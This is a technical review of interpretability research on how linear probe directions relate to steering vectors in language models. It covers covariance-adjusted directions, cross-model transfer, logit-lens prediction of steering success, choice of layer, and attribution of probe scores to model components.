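Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters: LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They compared a whole family of directions,

w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹d, rescaled to length 1

in which a small λ adjusts strongly for the covariance and a very large λ gives the mean difference. They measured λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate, which is 1 in the example above. Applied to that example, the formula gives these directions:

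| λ | Direction before rescaling | Angle from the mean difference | AUROC | Change in the sum from a push of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.90) | 42° | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| τ | (1, −0.45) | 24° | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 10τ | (1, −0.08) | 5° | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| No limit | (1, 0) | 0° | 0.76 | 1.00 |

In the real models, Σ has several thousand rows and columns. Sadeghi and Becker estimated it from fewer examples than that, so their estimate has no inverse and some λ is necessary.

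They studied truthfulness with questions and answers from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and sentiment with Yelp reviews. To steer, they added a multiple of w(λ) to the activations from the last token of the prompt onwards. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering changed the probability of the true answer relative to that of the most likely false one. For sentiment, they compared the probabilities of eight positive and eight negative words as continuations of "Overall, the experience was".

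A larger push usually has a larger effect, so a direction could look better only because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker controlled for this by comparing all directions at the same side effect, which they measured as the average KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without the push on 200 neutral sentences. The control isn't perfect, since two pushes that change the model's predictions equally on neutral sentences may change them by different amounts on the actual task.

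In all six combinations of model and concept, the best directions for reading had λ close to τ and AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.89. The best directions for steering had λ between 10τ and 316τ and were much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% of the mean difference's steering effect in LLaMA, 25% in Qwen and 64% in Gemma.

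The reverse also happened in Gemma, where the mean difference steered both truthfulness and sentiment but could barely read either, with AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.63. A low AUROC is therefore a poor reason to reject a steering vector.

A simple calculation accounts for much of this. It assumes that only the part of a push along the mean difference affects the behaviour. A direction's effect then depends on its cosine similarity with the mean difference and on how hard one can push along it before side effects reach the permitted limit. The directions at the probe end of the family had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit allowed pushes only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard as those along the mean difference, which was not enough to make up for their low cosines. The calculation correctly predicted where steering would peak in all six cases, but it was less accurate about the size of the effect. For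 truthfulness at λ = τ, it predicted 38% of the mean difference's effect in LLaMA and 33% in Gemma, while the measured values were 21% and 64%.

### The sentiment exception

For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, with 99% to 111% of its effect. A direction between the two steered better than either. When Sadeghi and Becker chose this direction on one part of the held-out data and tested it on another, its effect was 27% to 56% larger than the mean difference's.

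Most of this advantage came from a mismatch between the texts used to compute the directions and those used for steering. The researchers had computed the directions from the first 120 words of each review, but steered the model on prompts made of the first 24 words followed by the unfinished phrase. When they computed the directions from the steering prompts instead, the direction at λ = τ had only 22% to 54% of the mean difference's effect, compared with 76% to 100% before. The advantage of the intermediate direction disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank from 56% to 31% in Qwen. This control also shortened the texts used to compute the directions, so it doesn't show how much of the change came from matching those texts to the steering prompts.

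Matching the texts did not always favour the mean difference. For truthfulness, matching meant removing an instruction from the steering prompt. In Gemma, this cut the steering effect of the mean difference to about a third of what it had been, and the direction at λ = τ then steered 1.3 times as strongly as the mean difference. The best direction for steering was still closer to the mean difference than the best direction for reading was, but the mean difference was no longer a good choice for steering.

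The separation between reading and steering was more stable. In a sweep over ten depths in each model, it appeared in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The best ranges for reading and steering overlapped in four of those 59, which the rule allowed. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where the mean difference did not steer at all. Sadeghi and Becker also tried rotating activations towards a direction instead of adding it. The separation appeared in all four cases where rotation could reach the chosen level of side effect.

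Neither the probe's direction nor the mean difference steers well at every layer. At layer 28 of LLaMA, the best probe could still read truthfulness with an AUROC of 0.94, but steering with the mean difference had only about 2% of the effect it had at layer 10. Similarly, some concepts are easy to read but hard to steer.

A third concept, whether a model's answers to a factual question would all be wrong or missing, gave a weaker separation. The researchers steered towards "unknown" and counted how often the model switched to saying that it didn't know. Among wrong answers that the model had seldom repeated when asked several times, the mean difference raised this share by 44 percentage points in LLaMA, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The probe raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points, so it was much less effective than the mean difference in LLaMA but about as effective in the other two models. Among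 confident errors, the mean difference raised the share by only 2 to 5 points.

All of these directions come from a formula, and a logistic-regression probe trained on the same data could give a different direction. The truthfulness directions were also computed from the same dataset as the test questions, though from different questions. The study is good evidence for testing a probe direction before steering with it, but it doesn't provide a value of λ that works in every case.

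### Moving directions between models

The difference between filters and patterns also matters when researchers move a direction from one model to another. Suppose the matrix M(A→B) turns model A's activations into approximate activations of model B, and M(B→A) does the reverse. A steering vector v is a movement in A's space, so the corresponding movement in B is M(A→B)v. A probe w is a way of scoring. To score an activation h from model B with a probe from model A, one first converts h into A's space:

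w·(M(B→A)h) = (M(B→A)ᵀw)·h

The probe for model B is therefore M(B→A)ᵀw, which generally differs from M(A→B)w.

Sadeghi and Becker fitted these maps to 12,800 neutral texts and used them to transfer both kinds of direction between all pairs of models. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the AUROC above chance (0.5) that the receiving model's own probe achieved. The transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, which was a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of 12 comparisons.

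This suggests that the models are more alike in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed, but the comparison is rough. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so a probe can lose a lot of its separation between classes before its AUROC falls much. On a scale without that limit, the probes kept 65% to 79% and did better in nine comparisons. Nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive by the rules Sadeghi and Becker had fixed in advance. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text, which may have weakened the steering vectors.

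Moving vectors between models with the wrong formula gave clearer results. Probes moved into Gemma with the formula for steering vectors kept at most 17% of the amount by which their AUROC had exceeded 0.5. Gemma's mean differences had 62% to 81% of the expected steering effect in the other models when moved with the steering-vector formula, but at most 7% when moved with the probe formula. The right formula therefore depends on whether the vector is a filter, like a probe, or a pattern, like a steering vector, even if the two have the same number of coordinates.

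### Earlier comparisons and AxBench

The idea that the mean difference makes a better steering vector predates this experiment. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), which introduced a method for pushing models towards truthful answers while they run, compared the mean difference with a trained probe. Marks and Tegmark (2023) made the same comparison in *The Geometry of Truth*, a study of how models represent true and false statements. According to Sadeghi and Becker, both papers found that the mean difference can steer better. But comparing only two directions doesn't show whether a direction between them would steer better than either.

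*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, provides a larger comparison. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 144 training examples per concept. It measured detection by AUROC on held-out texts. For steering, a language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which were expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. The researchers chose the best steering strength separately for each method and concept, then tested it on other instructions.

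| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The mean difference and the linear probe detected concepts equally well, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high on steering. Its score was still low, and asking the model to include the concept worked far better.

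In Sadeghi and Becker's experiment, the mean difference was clearly worse at reading. The concepts in *AxBench*, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, may have been too easy to detect for this gap to show. A classifier based on word counts reached an AUROC of 0.914, so adjusting for covariance may have had little room to improve detection.

Choosing SAE latents with labelled examples raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, while their steering score fell slightly. An SAE reads a latent with one vector, a row of its matrix E, and writes it with another, a column of D, so better detection does not guarantee better steering. The low SAE scores also depended on how Wu and colleagues had chosen and labelled the latents. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used a different supervised procedure and brought SAE steering close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, which fine-tunes a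 small set of added weights.

The most important exception is ReFT-r1, introduced by Wu and colleagues, which trains one direction for both reading and steering. The direction's score sets how strongly to steer, and training adjusts the direction so that steering makes example responses with the concept more likely. The trained direction detected concepts about as well as the probe and steered more than five times as well. So the same direction can be good at both tasks if it is trained for both. Sadeghi and Becker's separation applies to their family of directions and does not rule out such a compromise elsewhere in activation space.

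### The causal inner product

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) relates reading and steering directions mathematically at the model's last step. There, the probability of a token y is proportional to exp(h·u(y)), where h is the final activation and u(y) is the output layer's vector for that token. If the differences u("queen") − u("king") and u("woman") − u("man") point in the same direction g, then for each pair, the model's log-odds for the female word over the male one are proportional to h·g.

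This means g can be used as a probe without being fitted to labelled texts. Because g comes only from pairs of words that differ in gender, it also does not pick up correlated concepts, whereas a probe fitted to a dataset in which most French texts were about men might partly detect French.

Let g be the reading direction for gender and f the reading direction for language, so that an activation h has gender score h·g and language score h·f. A steering vector v for gender should raise the gender score without changing other concepts that can vary independently, such as language, so it must satisfy v·g > 0 and v·f = 0. For example, suppose g = (1, 0) and f = (0.6, 0.8). Adding g to h raises the gender score by 1 but also raises the language score by 0.6. Adding v = (0.8, −0.6) raises the gender score by 0.8 and leaves the language score unchanged. In this example, the reading and steering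 directions for gender are about 37 degrees apart.

To get from one to the other, Park and colleagues replace the dot product with a causal inner product,

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀMb

where they choose the matrix M so that the reading directions of independent concepts have an inner product of zero. The steering direction is then v = Mg, because v·f = gᵀMf = 0. They estimate M as the inverse covariance of the token vectors u(y) over the whole vocabulary.

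Fisher's formula multiplies the mean difference by the inverse covariance of the activations to get a probe direction. The formula here multiplies a reading direction by the inverse covariance of the token vectors used to read the activations, which gives a steering direction. The two formulas are compatible because they use different covariances.

The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes the causal inner product as unifying probing and steering, but one still has to multiply a probe direction by M before adding it to an activation. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) presents the same step as a change of coordinates for activations and token vectors that leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged. In the new coordinates, the reading and steering directions are the same.

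Many coordinate systems give the same output, so training to predict tokens does not by itself determine the angles between concepts. Ordinary angles are still sometimes meaningful, and *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* suggests this is because gradient descent can favour solutions in which independent concepts are nearly at right angles.

Park and colleagues tested the theory on LLaMA-2-7B with 27 concepts. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, pairs of words that differed in the concept were much better aligned than random pairs. The direction from French to Spanish words separated French from Spanish Wikipedia texts, while the gender direction did not. In the steering test, they started with "Long live the" and added increasing multiples of the gender vector. "Queen" became the most likely next word, and "king" eventually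 dropped out of the top five. In a related test, the gender vector raised the odds of "queen" over "king" without affecting capitalisation, as measured by the odds of "King" over "king".

These results depend on the assumptions that each concept has two values, that the output word reveals which one applies, and that there are enough independent concepts for their directions to span the whole space. Across the vocabulary, a word's value for one concept must also be uncorrelated with its value for an independent one, even if the two are correlated in ordinary text. These conditions still allow many choices of M, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for picking the one they use.

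Right angles between concept directions are also weak support for the theory, because *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that this geometry appears practically everywhere, including where it should not. The steering tests are better evidence because they measure whether one concept changes while another stays the same.

Park and colleagues do not address intermediate layers, where Sadeghi and Becker added their vectors. An activation at an intermediate layer passes through more attention and MLP layers before it reaches the output layer, so the covariance of the vocabulary need not describe how the model uses that activation. No comparable formula is available for converting a probe at layer 14 into a steering vector.

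## When can a concept that a probe reads be steered?

Researchers have no formula for turning an intermediate-layer probe into a steering vector, so they have to try each direction on the model. For some properties that probes can read, no direction tried so far has steered the model usefully. Conversely, some vectors steer a model towards answers that the logit lens cannot detect at any layer.

### A readable error that steering did not correct

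In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer medical exam questions ten times each. When at least six of the ten answers to a question were right, Liu labelled the wrong ones "overthinking" if they were longer than 200 tokens, as nearly all were. The label doesn't mean that long reasoning caused the errors.

A linear probe on the last token of each answer found a statistically solid but weak signal separating overthinking errors from other wrong answers. Its accuracy was 71.6%, while a probe that never predicted "overthinking" would have scored 66.7%. The paper's abstract gives 71.6% as the balanced accuracy, but the detailed results give 62.3%. The probe identified only 34% of the overthinking errors.

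Liu then tried to correct the errors by steering, using 29 settings and 1,273 test questions. The settings included mean differences, probe directions, steering at several layers at once and combinations of up to five directions. None reliably improved accuracy. With a separate mean difference for each type of error, accuracy changed by −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.8 to +2.4. This result alone can't rule out a gain of two points. The 29 results together are stronger evidence, but they aren't independent, because they share the same questions and many use similar directions.

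The pushes were strong enough to change 38% to 56% of the answers in three settings that Liu examined more closely, but the changes did more harm than good. The probe's score on a question also did not correlate with the effect of steering on that question (r = −0.002), so it could not have been used to pick out the questions where steering would help.

Removing the overthinking direction did not help either. It lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing ten random directions, one at a time, raised it by an average of 0.3 points on a subset of 300 questions. The abstract calls the removal method LEACE, but Liu used the simpler projection along the mean difference and did not test LEACE itself. The drop in accuracy suggests that the model needs something along this direction. Liu notes that the direction might overlap with useful computation or might itself be necessary for correct reasoning.

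To check that the steering code worked, Liu used it to steer refusal on 50 borderline requests. For seven of them, pushing towards refusal produced more refusals than pushing towards compliance, and the reverse never happened (p = 0.008). So the code can change behaviour, but refusal is much easier to steer than the correctness of a medical answer. A refusal usually shows in the first few words, whereas a medical answer depends on a long chain of reasoning. The correct option also differs between questions, and a fixed vector that separates right answers from wrong ones contains no information about which option is right.

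Liu also trained a small nonlinear network that computed a different push for each activation. It raised accuracy by 2.8 points (p = 0.025), correcting 140 wrong answers but making 104 right ones wrong. The other pushes were the same for every activation, which may have been part of the problem. A probe for correctness was more useful for filtering answers than for steering. When Liu discarded the 40% of answers that the probe scored lowest, accuracy on the rest was 72.3%, a gain of 5.5 points.

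### Do stronger probes find better directions?

Liu's overthinking probe achieved an AUROC of 0.672, which might be too low for the direction to be useful. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) offer some evidence for this in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*. They asked eight models factual questions and then objected to the answers, for example by saying "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" They counted a flip whenever a model replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

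For each model, they computed the mean difference between activations before a flip and activations before the model kept its answer. They compared activations only within the same question, so that the direction could not just separate hard questions from easy ones. They decided before collecting data that a direction would count as usable only if its AUROC on held-out questions was at least 0.70. In three models, they then removed the direction at every layer and measured flips on new questions.

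| Model | AUROC of the direction | Flip rate before removal | Change in flip rate, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality, not its statistical significance, predicts whether its direction affects the model. The direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B was significant, with an AUROC well above the 0.580 threshold they calculated from shuffled labels, but removing it had no clear effect.

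Three models are too few to establish the rule, especially since they also differ in size and family. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes −4.8, so its effect could be as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. The result for Llama-3.1-8B excludes an effect of that size, but 13% of its conversations degenerated into repetition, with or without the direction. A fourth model, Qwen2.5-14B, had an AUROC of 0.720 and would have been a good test of the rule, but that run was postponed to save money.

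Other results contradict a simple AUROC threshold. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiment, Gemma's mean differences steered the model despite their low AUROCs. Liu's second probe separated overthinking errors from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy, but steering based on that contrast changed the model's accuracy by only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.296), and stronger steering lowered it. So a high AUROC does not guarantee that steering will work.

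### Predicting success with the logit lens

Another way to predict whether steering will work is to check whether the model's output layer can already decode the concept. Billa (2026) tested this in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* on 24 pairs of classes, such as Europe and Asia or solid and liquid. Each prompt had a single correct next token. At every layer, Billa measured the share of prompts for which the logit lens ranked that token first. He then added the difference between the two classes' mean activations to the activations for prompts from one class, and measured how much the probability of the other class's token rose.

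Across five models, a concept's best lens accuracy at any layer predicted its largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. On Gemma-2-2B, for example, the lens reached 41% accuracy for continents, and steering raised the target's probability by 0.198. For ancient and modern things, both figures were zero.

There is a simple reason for this. If we ignore the rescaling step before the output layer, adding a vector d to the final activation h gives the token scores

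W(h + d) = Wh + Wd

so a token's score rises by the dot product of d with that token's row of W. At earlier layers this is only an approximation, because the remaining layers also process the change. Parity shows how the prediction can fail. The lens was right for 27% of prompts about even and odd numbers, but the mean difference, passed through the output layer, ranked "odd" below more than 13,000 other tokens. Steering raised its probability by only 0.006.

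A trained probe was a much worse guide to which layer to steer. In five broader sets of tasks on Gemma-2-2B, logistic regression exceeded 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering at early layers had no effect. For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the layer chosen using the lens. For arithmetic, the difference was small, with increases of 0.113 and 0.130 respectively. Billa attributes the probe's high accuracy to the 2,304 coordinates it can use, but spare capacity alone would not improve accuracy on held-out prompts. The probe more likely relied on clues in the wording, which are available from the first layer.

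A floor effect also raises the correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. Many of the 24 concepts had a lens accuracy near zero and did not steer at all, which makes the overall ranking easy to predict. Among concepts with a lens accuracy above 10%, the correlation was 0.50 on Pythia-2.8B and 0.52 on Gemma-2-2B, but it stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 on the other three models. These figures are based on only 9 to 14 concepts per model.

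The more important limit is that every answer was a single token. The lens and the steering test both measured the same token at the output layer, so some agreement between them was inevitable. For the words "positive" and "negative", the lens was right only 13% of the time on Gemma-2-2B, and steering raised the target's probability by 0.019. But Tigges and colleagues made whole film reviews more negative by steering, so difficulty producing the word "negative" does not mean a text's tone is hard to change.

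### Steering a task without a readable answer

The logit lens can also fail where steering succeeds. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as naming a country's capital. Each vector was the average activation at the end of prompts with worked examples of the task, minus the average for prompts without examples. Nadaf then added the vector to the model's activations on new prompts without examples.

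Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models, which gave 72 cases. He counted steering as successful if more than 10% of the answers were right. He counted the lens as successful if, at some layer, the correct token was among its top ten for more than 10% of prompts.

| | Lens succeeds | Lens fails |
|---|---|---|
| Steering succeeds | 58 | 10 |
| Steering fails | 3 | 1 |

The researcher had expected the lens to find answers where steering failed, but this happened in only 3 cases, while steering worked where the lens failed in 10. In the most striking of these 10, adding a vector at layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B produced the right capital up to 88% of the time, while the lens never exceeded 5.6%.

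For the prompt about France, however, the lens was used to look for "Paris", while the vector carried something like "name the capital". The vector was the same for every country, so it could not contain the answer, and later layers still had to look up the capital. Even vectors that worked more than 90% of the time gave mostly meaningless tokens when passed through the output layer. Nadaf's vectors therefore show that meaningless tokens are an unreliable sign of why steering failed. Liu had relied on this sign to explain why steering with the overthinking direction failed.

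The comparison also favoured steering in two ways. First, Nadaf applied the lens to the model before steering. For capitals, the lens did best at the last layer, where it gives the model's own next-token prediction, so the unsteered model was not about to name the capital either. Second, he accepted a steered answer if it appeared within the next five tokens, but counted the lens as correct only if it gave the answer's first token immediately. A nonlinear probe did recover the answer in five of the ten cases.

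The low count of 3 in 72 does not show that readable concepts are nearly always steerable, because a trained probe can read much more than the logit lens can, as Billa's results at early layers show. The ten cases show that a vector may still be able to make the model produce an answer that a lens cannot find.

### Which layer to steer

Researchers often steer at the layer where a probe is most accurate. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tested this practice on three models that take text, audio and images. They trained probes to recognise five emotions and steered the models' writing towards an emotion by adding a mean difference with the data's two main directions of variation removed. A separate classifier then estimated how strongly the text expressed the emotion. The best layer for reading and the best layer for steering were 7 to 10 layers apart.

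| Study | Model and number of layers | What researchers steered | Best layer for reading | Best layer for steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, 28 | Emotion in text | 27 | 20 |
| Wang and colleagues | Phi-4-Multimodal, 32 | Emotion in text | 25 | 15 |
| Wang and colleagues | MiniCPM-o-4.5, 36 | Emotion in text | 10 | 19 |
| Billa | Gemma-2-2B, 26 | Next item in a sequence | 24, with the logit lens | 24 |
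| Nadaf | Llama-3.1-8B, 32 | Naming a capital | None, with the logit lens | 6.5 on average |

In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, steering towards joy at layer 27 raised the classifier's probability of joy by 0.02, no more than a random direction did. Steering at four earlier layers together raised it by 0.55. Wang and colleagues describe this as a 26-fold difference, but it compares four layers with one. Steering at layer 18 alone raised the probability by 0.15, which is about seven times the effect at layer 27.

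They also claim that the best layers for steering are in the same part of every model, roughly between the middle and three quarters of the way through. The evidence for this is weaker. In MiniCPM-o-4.5, steering towards joy at four layers had almost no effect, so the model's best layer may only be the best of several poor ones. The reading scores came from probes trained on audio or images and tested on text, and a probe trained on text might do best at a different layer.

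Their explanation is that steering works best after the model has formed a stable representation of the emotion but before it has selected its output words. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the target emotion's name typically entered the logit lens's top 50 tokens at layer 23, a few layers after the best layer for steering. A formula based on this idea, fitted separately to each model, predicted the best steering layer to within one layer in two models but was off by nine layers in MiniCPM-o-4.5.

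The other studies suggest that the best layer also depends on what the vector has to do. A vector for a single word can work near the end because it can act almost directly on the output layer, but a vector for a task has to be added at an early layer because later layers still have to carry out the task. These results come from different models and measures, so nobody has yet tested this explanation properly, but they are a good enough reason not to rely on one rule for choosing a layer.

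Steering can fail even at the middle layer, which is a common choice. Billa tried to steer Gemma-2-2B from London to Paris on prompts such as "Big Ben is located in". Steering at the middle layer (13) did not change the model's text, while steering at layer 22 made it continue with "the heart of Paris, France".

### Does successful steering show that concepts are linear?

Many researchers treat successful steering as evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) argues against relying on it in this way. In the version he tests, adding more of a direction should strengthen its concept, and adding two directions should combine their concepts.

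Hewitt used gradient descent to train a single vector that steers for four tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, when added at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steer for their own task but whose sum steers for an unrelated third task. Neither result fits the two predictions.

A small example shows how a network can respond this way. Let x be the strength of the push, and let r replace negative numbers with zero, as before. Then

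r(x − 1) − 2r(x − 2) + r(x − 3)

is 0 up to x = 1, rises to 1 at x = 2, and is 0 again from x = 3 onwards. An MLP could use this combination to trigger one task only at strengths near 2, and similar combinations to trigger other tasks at higher strengths. Whether Hewitt's vectors work this way is a separate question.

One objection is that gradient descent can find unnatural vectors that exploit quirks of the model, whereas a mean difference comes from activations the model produces. Hewitt replies that mean differences and SAE directions are no more natural. He argues that averages of activations in spaces with thousands of dimensions are strange too, and that trained vectors steer better. He asks anyone who relies on the distinction to define naturalness in a way that excludes his examples, and accepts that such a definition may exist.

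The reply is only partly convincing. A vector can steer well through a pathway that is normally inactive, so better steering does not make a vector more natural. One could call a push natural if the resulting activations resemble those the model produces on ordinary text. Many mean-difference vectors would probably fail that test too when added at high strength, which supports Hewitt's point. His experiments count against the strong form of the hypothesis, but they do not show that ordinary concept directions behave erratically at normal strengths, and he accepts that some directions may still be linear.

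Steering also can't identify a unique direction for a concept. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) proves that many different interventions at one layer can produce the same behaviour. In its experiments, perturbations at right angles to a steering vector worked nearly as well as the vector itself.

In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested whether steering vectors contain the concepts they are meant to express. He decomposed vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B into SAE latents and looked for the latent that matched each concept. The matching latent was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. This is evidence against the view that a steering vector encodes its concept, but the SAE may be partly responsible for the result, since its dictionary can miss a concept or split it across several latents.

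### Checks before reusing a probe direction

Anyone who wants to steer with a direction from a probe can avoid most of these problems with a few checks:

1. Make sure that the outcome measure can detect the change. In *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, Jisun (2026) steered three models towards two aspects of empathy. For sharing a person's feelings, an automatic score rose by 26%, 8% and 4% of the gap between replies to emotional and neutral prompts. For understanding what a person is going through, the score did not move. But the scoring model also could not reliably separate 16 pairs of replies written to differ in understanding, so nobody can tell whether steering failed.

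2. Use the same code to steer a concept that is known to respond, such as refusal. If that fails too, the problem may be in the code.

3. Compare the probe direction with the mean difference and with directions between them, because a probe is a filter and steering needs a pattern.

4. Try several layers and strengths, in both directions, on validation data. If the target is a single word, the logit lens can narrow down the layers cheaply. If the effect does not grow steadily with strength, the strength is not a simple dial for the concept.

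5. Compare the effect with that of random directions of the same length. Jisun's first random vectors were shorter than the empathy vectors, so he added a comparison with 12 vectors of equal length. The shift in shared feeling was larger than for any of the 12 in Qwen and Llama. Twelve are still few: even if the direction had no special effect, it would beat all of them about once in 13 tries.

6. Look at individual examples as well as the average. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested seven types of prompt. Steering worked on average for all of them, but it often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual examples.

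7. Test the final choice on new examples and measure side effects in more than one way. When Wang and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-Omni-7B towards joy, a language model that rated the text's fluency noticed almost no change. But the steered model had become worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text, with its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rising from 5.62 to 8.39.

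## Can a probe explain where an output came from?

Suppose a linear probe gives a film review a strongly negative score, and the model then writes a harsh verdict on the film. An investigator might ask which parts of the model produced the score, whether the negative sentiment affected the verdict, or how much of the activation relates to sentiment. Researchers call all three attribution, but the questions need different methods, and an accurate linear probe gives only part of the answer to each.

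| Question | What the method measures | What an accurate linear probe licenses |
|---|---|---|
| Which components wrote the probe's score? | Each component's share of the score | An exact split, but only of that probe's score |
| Does the concept affect the output? | How the output responds to a small push along the concept's direction | A direction worth testing |
| How much of the activation does the concept account for? | How much worse known features predict the activation when the concept is left out | The conclusion that the concept, taken alone, accounts for some of the variation |

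### Which components wrote the score?

Because the residual stream is a sum, a linear probe's score splits into one term per component. An attention layer's update is itself a sum over its heads, which are parallel units that each gather information from earlier tokens, so each head gets a term of its own:

score = w·(token vector) + Σ w·(output of each head) + Σ w·(output of each MLP) + b

Take a probe with weights (2, −1) and b = −1, and a tiny model with two heads and one MLP.

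| Component | Output | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Token vector | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Head A | (2, 1) | 3 |
| Head B | (−0.5, 1) | −2 |
| MLP | (1, 0) | 2 |
| Sum | (3, 2.5) | 3.5 |

Adding b gives a score of 2.5. Head A raised it most, and head B lowered it.

These shares depend on which probe is used. A probe with weights (2, 0) might classify texts just as well, but it would give head B a share of −1. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found this problem when they divided a logistic-regression truth probe among SAE latents. When they changed the strength of the penalty, the probe's training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but the list of the 30 most heavily weighted latents changed greatly. In the most extreme comparison between two lists, only 7% of the latents on either list were on both.

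If the probe reads the activation after the model has divided it by its root mean square, a component's share of the probe's score can differ from the effect that removing the component would have on that score. The division shrinks every share by the same factor, so the split remains exact. In the example, the root mean square is 2.76, and head A's share becomes 1.09. But removing head A would also make the activation smaller, so the model would divide by 1.27 instead, and the score would fall by only 0.88.

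The same arithmetic can split a token's output score among the components, using the output layer's row for that token as w. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) describes this method, usually called direct logit attribution. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applied it to a model choosing between two labels. Attention in layers 30 to 35 added 0.66 to one label's lead over the other, attention in layers 21 to 29 added 0.14, and the late MLPs subtracted 0.11. But the late heads were copying the answer from earlier heads, which had collected the labels from the prompt. Direct logit attribution assigns a contribution to the last component that wrote the information, even if that component only copied it.

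A head's output is a weighted sum over earlier tokens, so one can also divide its share among those tokens. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, did this with probes for relations such as "child", applied just before the model wrote the second person's name. With five relations and five training examples of each, probes on the separate head outputs were 89.7% to 91.1% accurate across four models, compared with 75.1% to 86.8% for probes on the undivided attention output. The token shares suggested that misleading words caused only a small fraction of the errors. Popovič and Färber stress that the method explains the probe's decision, not the model's computation. It also treats the attention weights as fixed, so it doesn't count a token's effect on those weights.

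There is no unique way to divide a nonlinear probe's score among components. Suppose the score is x₁x₂, component A writes (1, 0) and component B writes (0, 1), so the score is 1. Removing either component lowers it to 0, so each seems responsible for the whole score. Multiplying each component's output by the probe's gradient also gives each a share of 1, for a total of 2. Path methods avoid this double counting by moving the activation from a baseline, such as zero, to its actual value and crediting each component with the changes in score it causes along the way. Each component gets 0.5 if A and B grow together, but B gets the full 1 if A grows first. Both splits add up to 1, and nothing about the probe makes one more correct than the other.

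The attention probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* pose the same problem. Their token weights must add up to 1, so a token can change the score just by taking weight away from other tokens.

### Does the output depend on those components?

To find out, one has to intervene on the model. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) approximated the MLPs of Gemma-2-2B with sparse features, similar to SAE latents. On the same prompts, they identified the features that contributed most to a mean-difference probe's score and those that contributed most to the model's next token. They then removed either the features important to only one of the two or the features important to both.

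| Concept | Features removed | Probe score before | Probe score after | Prompts with a changed next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Probe only | 102.5 | 41.3 | 0% |
| Toxicity | Next token only | 102.5 | 101.8 | 100% |
| Toxicity | Shared | 102.5 | 36.5 | 38% |
| Truthfulness | Probe only | 41.9 | 29.8 | 25% |
| Truthfulness | Next token only | 41.9 | 41.8 | 100% |
| Truthfulness | Shared | 41.9 | 2.9 | 67% |

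Ablating the features that attribution had linked to the probe's score lowered that score, as expected. Removing the features linked only to the probe made no difference to the next token for toxicity, but it changed a quarter of the tokens for truthfulness, so the features behind the probe's score were less separate from those behind the output in that case.

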